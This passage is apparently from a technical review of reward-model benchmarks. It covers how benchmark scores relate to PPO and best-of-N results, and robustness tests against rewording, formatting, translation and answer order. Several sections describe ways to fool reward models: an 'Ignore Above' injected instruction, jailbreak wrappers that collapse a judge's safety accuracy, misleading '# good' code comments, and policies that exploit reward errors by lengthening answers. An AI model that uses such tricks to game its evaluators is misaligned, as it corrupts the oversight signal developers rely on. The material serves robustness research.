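| 9 built on Tülu 3, with Tülu data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tülu 3, with flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
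| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tülu 3, with Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

GPT-4o labeled the comparisons in the Tülu data. The Skywork collection draws on existing preference datasets and is popular for training reward models that do well on benchmarks.

RewardBench 2 did identify bad reward models. The researchers had deliberately trained three on reversed preferences, and these had the lowest benchmark scores. The worst of them lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

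Above that level, benchmark scores said little about policy performance. The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, while their policies differ by only 1.2 points. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. Another reward model, trained for three passes at a high learning rate, scored 49.8, yet its policy still reached 60.2. Ivison and colleagues had already seen policy performance level off in much the same way with fewer reward models.

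The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from this policy. Yet the one with the top RewardBench 2 score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A developer who chose that model for its benchmark score and confirmed the choice with best-of-N sampling would have seen almost no improvement.

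RewardBench 2 describes its benchmark in the abstract as "highly correlated with downstream performance," which is accurate for best-of-N sampling but misleading for PPO. In the conclusion, it more carefully calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

### One correlation, two signs

Malik and colleagues publish scores that can also be used to check other benchmarks against the same PPO runs. The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the policy's average score after PPO, first for all 17 reward models and then without the three trained on reversed preferences.

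| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the 3 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 |

Every correlation changes from strongly positive to negative. The positive values come mostly from the one disastrous policy. Removing it alone lowers the RewardBench 2 correlation from 0.72 to 0.21. The negative values come mostly from the reward models that were a poor match for the policy. These models had high benchmark scores but disappointing results. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the RewardBench 2 correlation is −0.26, but the policies are so similar that this is probably noise.

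A reported correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows how widely the reward models varied in quality, because including a few terrible ones makes almost any benchmark look good. A developer choosing between respectable candidates needs to know how well the benchmark separates those. In *R-Align* (2026), one benchmark did this poorly. The generative reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and the correlation with the trained policies' performance was only 0.37.

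### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the failures of high-scoring reward models to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, in either lineage or prompts. Lineage here includes later training as well as the pretrained model, so Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have different lineages even though both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

Some runs allow fairly clean comparisons. Two reward models built on Tülu and one built on Llama Instruct had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. The Tülu reward models led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the Llama one led to a policy that scored 56.4. The gap was larger with the combined Tülu and Skywork data, where the policy scores were 60.4 for Tülu and 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama. Changing the data but not the lineage had a smaller effect. A Tülu reward model trained only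 on Skywork data, with the same settings, led to a policy that scored 58.5.

The researchers repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This check is useful but narrow, because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the scores. If Llama-based and Tülu-based reward models score on very different scales, changing the coefficient by a factor of about 1.5 might not make the comparison fair. Whether this matters depends on how the training code normalizes rewards.

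All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, as the policy. The researchers left out reward models with other tokenizers because mixing tokenizers is harder to implement. This excluded the ones built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which had the best average on RewardBench 2 of all the smaller models they trained. The experiment therefore covers one policy and two closely related lineages. It is strong evidence that a mismatch can ruin a good reward model's results, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether more distant lineages do worse.

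The cause is also unclear. The same paper reports that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on or from related models. A Tülu-based reward model might therefore score a Tülu policy's answers somewhat higher, but raising the scores of all the policy's answers wouldn't help it learn which ones are better.

Best-of-N results can also fail to carry over to PPO for reasons other than lineage. In a simulated-reward experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three methods of training a reward model gave similar results under best-of-N sampling. Under PPO, the policies trained with reward models from two of these methods soon began to deteriorate as they exploited errors in the rewards.

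### Why the two experiments disagree

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy was a fairly good predictor among strong reward models, but Malik and colleagues found that it was a bad one. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

The training method probably matters most. In the DPO experiment, each reward model only ranked answers from the starting policy, which is very close to what ranking accuracy measures. PPO also uses the sizes of the scores, including their spread across the policy's answers, and it needs scores for new answers throughout training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may place different demands on a reward model, and they limit their conclusions to the policy and algorithm they used.

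The outcomes also differ. Votes are sensitive to tone, length and formatting, which preference training changes easily. Mathematics and factual recall depend more on what the policy already knows, so several adequate reward models may all bring it to about the same level. The flat results under PPO could reflect a limit of the policy or its prompts, and other tests might have shown differences that these nine benchmarks missed.

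The choice of reward models also matters. Each experiment started from one policy. Malik and colleagues deliberately varied how well the reward models matched it, while Frick and colleagues chose popular ones from several families without considering the match. Frick and colleagues' ratings don't support a simple rule about lineage. InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the Llama policy's rating by 26 points despite coming from a different family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which shares the policy's base model, didn't raise it at all. Perhaps lineage matters less for DPO, where the reward model only labels pairs, but two reward models are too few to tell.

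No published experiment varies these factors one at a time. An experiment would show which factor is responsible if it trained the same policy with the same reward models by both DPO and PPO, and judged all the results by both votes and benchmarks.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

Both benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone, or at least for most voters. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Its questions came with criteria describing what the asker was looking for. A language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, which gave 2,830 pairs.

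Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's criteria, they gave the preferred answers above 4.8 out of 5 and the others below 1.5. The best reward model chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave the same model the user's criteria and profile, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%.

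The main test's score is a doubtful measure of personalization, because the reward models received no information about the user. They could succeed only where the user wanted what most people want, or where the preferred answer was better in general. Raters did find the preferred answers somewhat better in general. In one subject area, preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and rejected answers averaged 4.30. Adding the user's history to the prompt usually made the models perform worse, since ordinary reward models have not learned to use it.

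Ma and colleagues also checked their benchmark against trained policies, and they claim in the abstract that it has a significantly higher correlation with downstream performance than existing benchmarks. Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalized comparisons reached at most 0.14. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and swapping two models in the ranking can move it from 0.14 to 0.37.

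The paper puts more weight on NDCG, a measure that is higher when a ranking places the best items near the top. The benchmark scored 0.92 on it for best-of-N sampling and 0.93 for PPO. In the version used here, the six reward models are worth 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from best to worst, before a discount for position, so the best one alone accounts for more than half of the total. The benchmark ranked that model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark produced the second-best results with both methods, but ranking it last lowers NDCG only slightly.

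Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by correctly noting that about 1,000 pairs per subject are enough to estimate each reward model's accuracy to within roughly 3 percentage points. But the small number of reward models is the larger source of uncertainty, and more pairs cannot reduce it.

Another problem with the PPO runs is that the policy had only half a billion parameters and the researchers set the KL penalty to zero. The results were erratic, with one policy scoring 0.36 in one subject, up from the untrained model's 0.15, but 0.02 in another, down from 0.14. Two of the six policies scored below the untrained model on average. The check gives some evidence of how reward models behave under optimization without a KL penalty, but it can't show that the benchmark predicts the outcome of ordinary RLHF.

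### Reusing the recipe

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a model from the policy's own lineage with the data and settings of the top reward model on the leaderboard, rather than download that reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they consider a high-scoring ready-made reward model a reasonable choice.

Following this advice takes relatively little compute. Training one of the researchers' 8-billion-parameter reward models took 64 GPU hours per pass through the data, a twelfth of the compute for a PPO run. There is also some evidence that recipes transfer between models. For all five smaller models on which the researchers made the comparison, combining the Tülu and Skywork data gave a higher average score on RewardBench 2 than using either alone. The gain ranged from 1.5 points for Tülu 3 8B SFT to almost 9 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

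Training settings transfer less reliably. A second pass through the Tülu data raised one reward model's score from 57.2 to 60.1 when the learning rate was low, but lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9 when it was high. A developer who borrows a recipe would have to tune these settings again.

The PPO results are much stronger evidence for building a reward model on the policy's own lineage than for copying the highest-scoring recipe, since very different recipes led to nearly identical policies once the lineage and prompts matched. A recipe's data may also need to change. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right lineage and high benchmark scores, but their policies finished 1.6 and 3.1 points below the average of the well-matched ones. Developers should therefore add comparisons on the kinds of prompts they will use to train the policy.

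## Tests that change the format, wording, language or domain of the input

Benchmarks present each prompt and answer in one fixed form. If a reward model scores answers on their content, its ranking should stay the same when the form changes but the same answer is still better. Researchers have tested this with changes ranging from software settings that leave the text untouched to translation into another language.

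### Same text, different score

A user of RewardBench's command-line tool reported that one reward model matched 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% of a dataset's preference labels, depending on whether the tool processed one, two or three items at a time. This *batch size* should not affect the scores. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes several ways such differences arise.

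The software that runs a reward model may read the score from the wrong place. A typical reward model processes text as tokens from left to right, so only the last position has information about the whole answer. The software therefore takes the score from the end-of-sequence token, which marks where the text stops. One reward model's tokenizer shortened long inputs by cutting tokens off the end and did not put the end-of-sequence token back, so the software could no longer find the right position.

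Padding can cause similar trouble. All items in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. That reward model used the same token as filler and as the end marker, so the software had to work out which copy marked the real end. The RewardBench team turned truncation off and moved the filler to the start of the text.

A *chat template* adds markers that show where the user's message stops and the answer starts. A reward model learns to score text with one set of markers, and a different set makes the input unfamiliar. The user had chosen the wrong template. With the right one, and with the fixes to truncation and padding, accuracy was between 45.2% and 46.1% at four batch sizes. With the wrong one it was slightly higher, between 46.5% and 47.9%, so a better score doesn't prove that the setup is correct. (The model's name suggests that it scores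 harmfulness rather than quality, which would explain why it does worse than guessing.)

Numerical precision also affects scores, because a reward model adds up many rounded numbers and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Neighboring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.004 apart in float16, a common 16-bit format, and about 0.03 apart in bfloat16, which covers a wider range. Avoiding 16-bit numbers reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

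Outright bugs can do more damage. One implementation scored five copies of the same text in a single batch anywhere from −1.98 to −2.74.

Before the fixes, increasing the batch size from 1 to 5 raised the user's result from 43.1% to 47.7%, a net change of 45 pairs out of 985. Even a strong, correctly implemented reward model moved from 76.4% to 77.6% after the fixes. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. It also suggests that reward models with a larger average gap between chosen and rejected answers are less sensitive to this noise. That is plausible, but in two of its own examples, a model with an average gap of 2.6 moved by 1.1 points and one with a gap of 0.8 moved by 1.0. These are net changes, though, so pairs that flip in opposite directions cancel out.

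### Changing the wording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the text of RewardBench's items with 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some of these, such as putting ten quotation marks around an answer, make it slightly worse, so the researchers usually applied the same change to both answers and checked only their ranking.

The transformations fall into three classes. *Controlled* ones use fixed templates. For example, "Ignore Above" puts the better answer in front of the prompt, along with an instruction to ignore it. *Naturalistic* ones imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in use, such as typos, speech recognition errors, or a paraphrase by another language model. *Domain-targeted* ones apply to code, math or safety. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a buggy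 one.

The researchers tested ten reward models with high RewardBench scores. The table shows three of these models' accuracy before and after some of the changes. Skywork-Reward and InternLM2 return a number, while Skywork-Critic is a language model that picks one of two answers.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
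| Better answer before the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Other program pasted after the end | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

Paraphrasing hurt all three more than typos did, although paraphrased text is much easier to read. Wu and colleagues generated the paraphrases with Llama 3 70B and checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning, which could explain some of the harm.

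Misleading comments pushed eight of the ten reward models below 50%, which is worse than guessing. When both programs had the comment "# bad" on every line, nine of the ten still chose correctly at least 88% of the time. The misleading comments therefore lowered accuracy by contradicting the code, and most of the reward models gave them more weight than whether the program worked. Seven reward models also fell below 50% in the last test in the table, where the pasted code comes after a return statement and never runs.

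The safety tests wrapped harmful requests in well-known jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. Most reward models still favored refusals, but the score of one generative reward model with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% under one jailbreak and to 12% under another. Generative reward models are also sensitive to the wording of their judging instructions, and in these tests the jailbreak was part of the text they read.

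Another test encoded the prompt by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet, but left the answers readable. Nine of the ten reward models still picked the better answer 59% to 80% of the time. Some may have decoded the prompt, or part of the models' RewardBench accuracy may not depend on the question. One flaw in the test is that the instruction printed in the paper wrongly describes a shift of 13 places.

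In 18 of the 28 cases, the transformation also changed which of the seven reward models that return a number had the highest accuracy. One reward model's score rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true," which suggests that its original score was no more trustworthy than its altered ones.

### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more robust. Their training data gave each answer a human rating $s$. For each answer $y$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ and minimized

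$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the rating. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares the accuracy of this *regularized* reward model with that of one trained the standard way, on both the original RewardBench items and the altered ones.

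| Category | Original: standard | Original: regularized | Altered: standard | Altered: regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The researchers emphasize the size of the drop in accuracy, which regularization cut by about half for chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9. But 3.1 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items. For safety, the drop shrank only because the regularized model was less accurate on the original items, and it was less accurate on the altered ones too. This may be because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

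The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On all other transformations together, the drop for chat shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3, and the drop for reasoning from 21.9 to 16.6. Oddly, the regularized model was hardly more robust to paraphrases of hard chat items, and slightly less robust to paraphrases in the reasoning category. The method may work mainly by making scores depend less on surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases to the training data as extra rated answers helped less, leaving a drop of 12.2 points for chat.

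### Style against substance

Of all surface features, reward models most often reward length and formatting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it still scored 4.47, which rounds to the same bfloat16 value as 4.48. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

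RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, math and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer. For chat, the researchers made GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, they sampled many answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Easy* accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, *normal* accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and *hard* accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

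A smaller grid, with scores in parentheses, shows why this separation is useful. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 2 points for an elaborate style.

| | Wrong, plain (0) | Wrong, elaborate (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct, plain (1)** | Correct answer wins | Wrong answer wins |
| **Correct, elaborate (3)** | Correct answer wins | Correct answer wins |

Its average accuracy is 75%, the same as that of a second reward model that ignores style but gets a random quarter of all comparisons wrong. The two would affect training very differently. A policy trained on the second gains nothing from elaborating. A policy trained on the first gains twice as much from elaborating as from being right, and elaborating is usually easier.

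RM-Bench contains a real pair like this. In the table, the last two reward models have almost the same average and opposite style preferences.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
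| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Thirteen of the 20 reward models with the best averages scored below 50% on hard comparisons. The model with the highest average scored only 28.4% on hard math and 30.7% on hard code. The top five averages are within 1.8 points of one another, which is no more than the error expected from software settings alone, according to Interconnects, so their order isn't very informative. The differences in accuracy on hard comparisons are much larger.

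SOLAR's preference for plain answers is unusual. It is a chat model trained with DPO, and such a model can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score. The usual formula compares these probabilities with those of the model before DPO. When that earlier model isn't available, Liu and colleagues use only the answer's log probability, which falls with every added token and so favors short answers. This may explain SOLAR's preference. In a separate comparison on four datasets, DPO models beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points when the earlier model was available, and did worse when it wasn't.

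Another possible remedy is to score correctness and length separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does this, but its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In math and code, the two groups' scores largely overlapped.

A preference for length isn't always a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn this preference. In RM-Bench, the correct answer is always supposed to win, even when a correct chat answer of about 40 tokens is compared with a wrong one of 400 to 500 that may contain only a few errors. Some readers would prefer the longer answer, especially if the error is minor. Even in the normal comparisons, length is not fully balanced, since the detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than the correct ones. The low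 scores in math and code are more worrying, because a long solution with the wrong result has little value.

RM-Bench has since become a common test. *RM-R1* (2025) uses it alongside two other benchmarks and says it demands the most reasoning of the three. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says RewardBench is no longer relevant for the best recent reward models. It also reports that the best reward model on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs that differ in correctness, scored only 64.3%.

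### Clues in math benchmarks

In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solutions give the final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong ones give it after a "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can pick the correct solution from its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell for nine of the ten reward models. Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell the most, from 95% to 73%.

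The labels may be unreliable as well. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind these pairs are wrong. If the pairs contain similar errors, an accuracy above 95% would be suspicious.

This paper introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark of 483 problems. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human original, and nine wrong solutions by various models. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones.

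According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on RewardBench's math pairs had risen above 95%, while most reward models reached only about 30% or less on RewardMATH. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because RewardMATH has one correct and nine wrong solutions per problem, so guessing yields 10% rather than the 50% it yields on a pair. A reward model that scored the correct solution above each wrong one 87.5% of the time, independently of the other comparisons, would rank it first on $0.875^9$, or about 30%, of the problems. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses only one of the nine wrong solutions, picked at random, which brings the guessing rate back to 50%.

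The changes in rank are better evidence of a problem than the drop in scores. One small reward model from the OpenAssistant project was near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had been last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward did best on RewardMATH. It also has the highest math score among the top 20 on RM-Bench, where the correct and wrong answers come from a single model, so its strong math results hold across two quite different benchmark designs.

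Most language models that rated each solution separately scored close to zero on RewardMATH. They tended to give correct and wrong solutions the same rating, and a tie counts as a failure.

Researchers have also begun to test process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines two families of these models and sets out four requirements. First, the score should stay the same when a solution is rephrased. Second, it should fall when someone inserts an invented step or pairs the solution with the wrong problem. Third, it should stay within bounds when an attacker adds text designed to raise it. Fourth, training a policy against the score should improve the policy's actual accuracy. Any test of this kind needs the second requirement, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet the first.

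How a process reward model combines its step scores can affect its robustness. One of the two families uses the score of the last step, and the other uses the lowest step score. With the second method, an awkward but correct sentence anywhere in a solution could lower the score of the whole solution.

### Changing the language

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed items that were badly translated or that make sense only in English. This left about 2,870 items in each language, so a reward model's choices can be compared across languages item by item.

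All the reward models tested did worse in the other languages than in English. Generative reward models lost 3 points on average and at most 6. Ordinary reward models and DPO models lost more than 8 points on average, and the worst model of each type lost more than 13. Scores in English still predicted scores in the other languages well, with a correlation of 0.92 across models.

Averages over languages hide large differences here too. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 82% and 85% in every language. URM-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model, scored 80% in Spanish but only 64% in Hebrew. Its losses were largest in chat, at almost 21 points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 points there. Averaged across all reward models, scores were highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Scores were generally higher in languages with more available data.

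A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages but wrong about different items in each. Gureja and colleagues therefore measured how often each model chose the same answer as it had in English, corrected for chance. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B over the 23 languages (76.6% against 71.8%), but its choices were less consistent with those it made in English.

Part of the decline may come from the translations. When the researchers replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points. That is nearly as much as generative reward models lost when tested in other languages instead of English, so better translations might reduce their loss considerably. Translation quality probably does not explain the larger losses of the other types.

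Translation can also change which answer people prefer. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original English labels on 80% to 87% of a sample. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers refined the data, but this isn't an independent check because they had discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated some labels. They also found cases in which the preferred answer really did differ between languages, though they don't claim to measure cultural preferences.

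M-RewardBench adds a task that RewardBench lacks, choosing the better of two translations. Gehrmann used the hard pairs to argue that reward model researchers overlook older tools. A 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters chose correctly on 86% of the English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But Gehrmann compared the metric with only two language models, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B. In Gureja and colleagues' own results, two other language models reached 85% on the same 100 pairs, one pair fewer than the metric. On Chinese-to-English pairs, the metric scored only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

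### Would a policy write such answers?

Many of the inputs in these tests are unrealistic. Users rarely encode their requests, and policies don't normally write "# good" after every line of code. A reward model could fail such tests and still train a good policy. But training makes a policy more likely to write whatever the reward model overrates, so an error that is harmless on the policy's current answers may matter later.

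Each point is right about some of the tests. A policy writes the answers but doesn't control the prompts, so encoded prompts and jailbreaks matter only if similar prompts appear in training or come from real users. Misleading comments and Markdown formatting are part of the answer, so the policy can produce them itself.

The policy also has to produce an answer that the reward model misjudges before training can reinforce the error. If the policy initially puts praise in the code comments of one answer in a million, the expected number of such answers at that rate is less than one in a run like Nemotron-Cascade's, which sampled about 819,000 answers. This fits the result by Shang and colleagues that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect policy gradient training over a fixed time. But answers differ in length and formatting in almost every batch, so training can immediately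 begin to exploit a reward model's preference for a certain length or format. In Nemotron-Cascade, the smallest reward model led to a policy that raised its reward by writing longer answers.

Paraphrases are also a realistic case, because every answer can be worded in many ways and a policy can learn to use the wordings that score well without improving the content. The paraphrase and style results therefore deserve more attention than the more dramatic failures on encoded prompts.

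A developer can also try to correct the errors as they appear. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) replaces the usual frozen reward model with one that learns from the policy during training. Compared with ordinary RLOO, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after controlling for length. The smaller gain after controlling for length suggests that longer answers account for some of the uncontrolled improvement, though the paper credits the whole gain to the better reward model.

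### Does robustness lead to better policies?

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they used the regularized and standard reward models to choose answers. They sampled 64 answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, let each reward model choose one, and had a language model judge the two choices. The regularized model's choice won up to 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned one policy on each reward model's choices and compared the policies' answers. The policy trained on the regularized model's choices won.

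With thousands of prompts, 59% is clearly better than chance. To check whether the judge simply preferred longer answers, the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. The regularized model then won 58% and 57% of the time in two best-of-64 comparisons, but only 52% after fine-tuning. These checks used 100 to 250 pairs each, so the last result could easily be chance. The judge was also the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases for training. Neither best-of-64 nor this fine-tuning optimizes against a reward model as hard as policy gradient training does.

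Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used a policy gradient method, RLOO. With their more robust 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 40% shorter and its win rate was 7% higher. This is encouraging because the higher win rate can't have come from longer answers. It fits the idea that with less robust reward models, some of the training goes into making answers longer.

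The evidence for RM-Bench as a predictor is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies that PPO had produced from them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat had policies whose scores depended less on style. For math, code and safety, they report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench and the policies' results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the correlation strong in the abstract but moderate in the body of the paper, with a p-value of 0.07. The p-values imply 12 data points, which matches four reward models on three kinds of task. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.85. The researchers also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code. They did this because code answers tend to share one style, but such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

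In later PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench's overall score correlated strongly with policy performance only when the comparison included three deliberately bad reward models. This result is weak evidence about hard accuracy, because the overall score averages it with easy and normal accuracy. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score on its weakest domain predicts policy performance slightly better than its mean score across domains. This also favors looking at the lowest scores, but the finding comes from only nine policies.

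However, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on a test set predicted performance under PPO less well when they reworded more of its prompts. A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar wording may matter less if the policy never trains on prompts worded that way.

Malik and colleagues also note that RM-Bench, RewardMATH, reWordBench and M-RewardBench, like PPE's correctness tests, reuse prompts from earlier benchmarks. For reWordBench this is deliberate, because it compares the original wording with the altered one.

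Gureja and colleagues trained no policies, and they say it is unclear whether a high score on M-RewardBench correlates with better results on multilingual tasks.

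## Checking the written reasons of generative reward models

An evaluator can inspect a generative reward model's written reasons as well as its choice. But that choice can change with the judging instructions or the order of the answers, even if the prompt and the two answers stay the same.

### Judging prompts and answer order

Frick and colleagues tested ordinary language models as judges on PPE, their benchmark of human votes and checkable answers. They used two judging prompts, taken from the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the votes again limited to hard prompts.

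| Judge | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Votes, Arena-Hard prompt | Votes, AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 59 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 56 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63 | 59 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

On correctness, Claude was one point behind the best of the nine reward models with the Arena-Hard prompt, but behind eight of them with the AlpacaEval prompt. Most of the difference between prompts came from mathematics (86% against 63%) and general knowledge (81% against 66%), while programming scores hardly changed. Llama agreed with voters slightly more often under the AlpacaEval prompt, so neither prompt is best for every judge. A published accuracy therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

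A judge's verdict often depends on the order of the answers, though it shouldn't. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, twelve judges kept the same verdict when the answers were swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They picked the first answer in both orders 15.0% of the time, and the second answer in both orders 4.2% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Among 21 judges, the deviation ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. A judge with a small deviation can still give unstable verdicts, because favoring the first answer on some prompts and the second on others can cancel out in the average.

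Verdicts that change with the order of the responses are close to guesses. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict in the original order matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdicts flipped. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, but this doubles the compute. The paper also shows that a linear classifier can predict flips from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, so a developer might be able to skip some of the second runs.

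Some of the measured order effect comes from how evaluators read the verdict. To save compute, some software reads it from the probabilities of the judge's first token, before the judge has written anything. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 pairs on which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. Swapping the two responses changed the winner 89.7% of the time with this shortcut, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its judgment first. The shortcut changed accuracy by less than a point in most conditions, so checking only accuracy would not reveal the problem.

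Scoring answers against a written rubric doesn't remove the effect either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic reordering within the judging prompt changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. In best-of-N sampling, that would change which answer the user gets.

### Near-equal accuracy, opposite results

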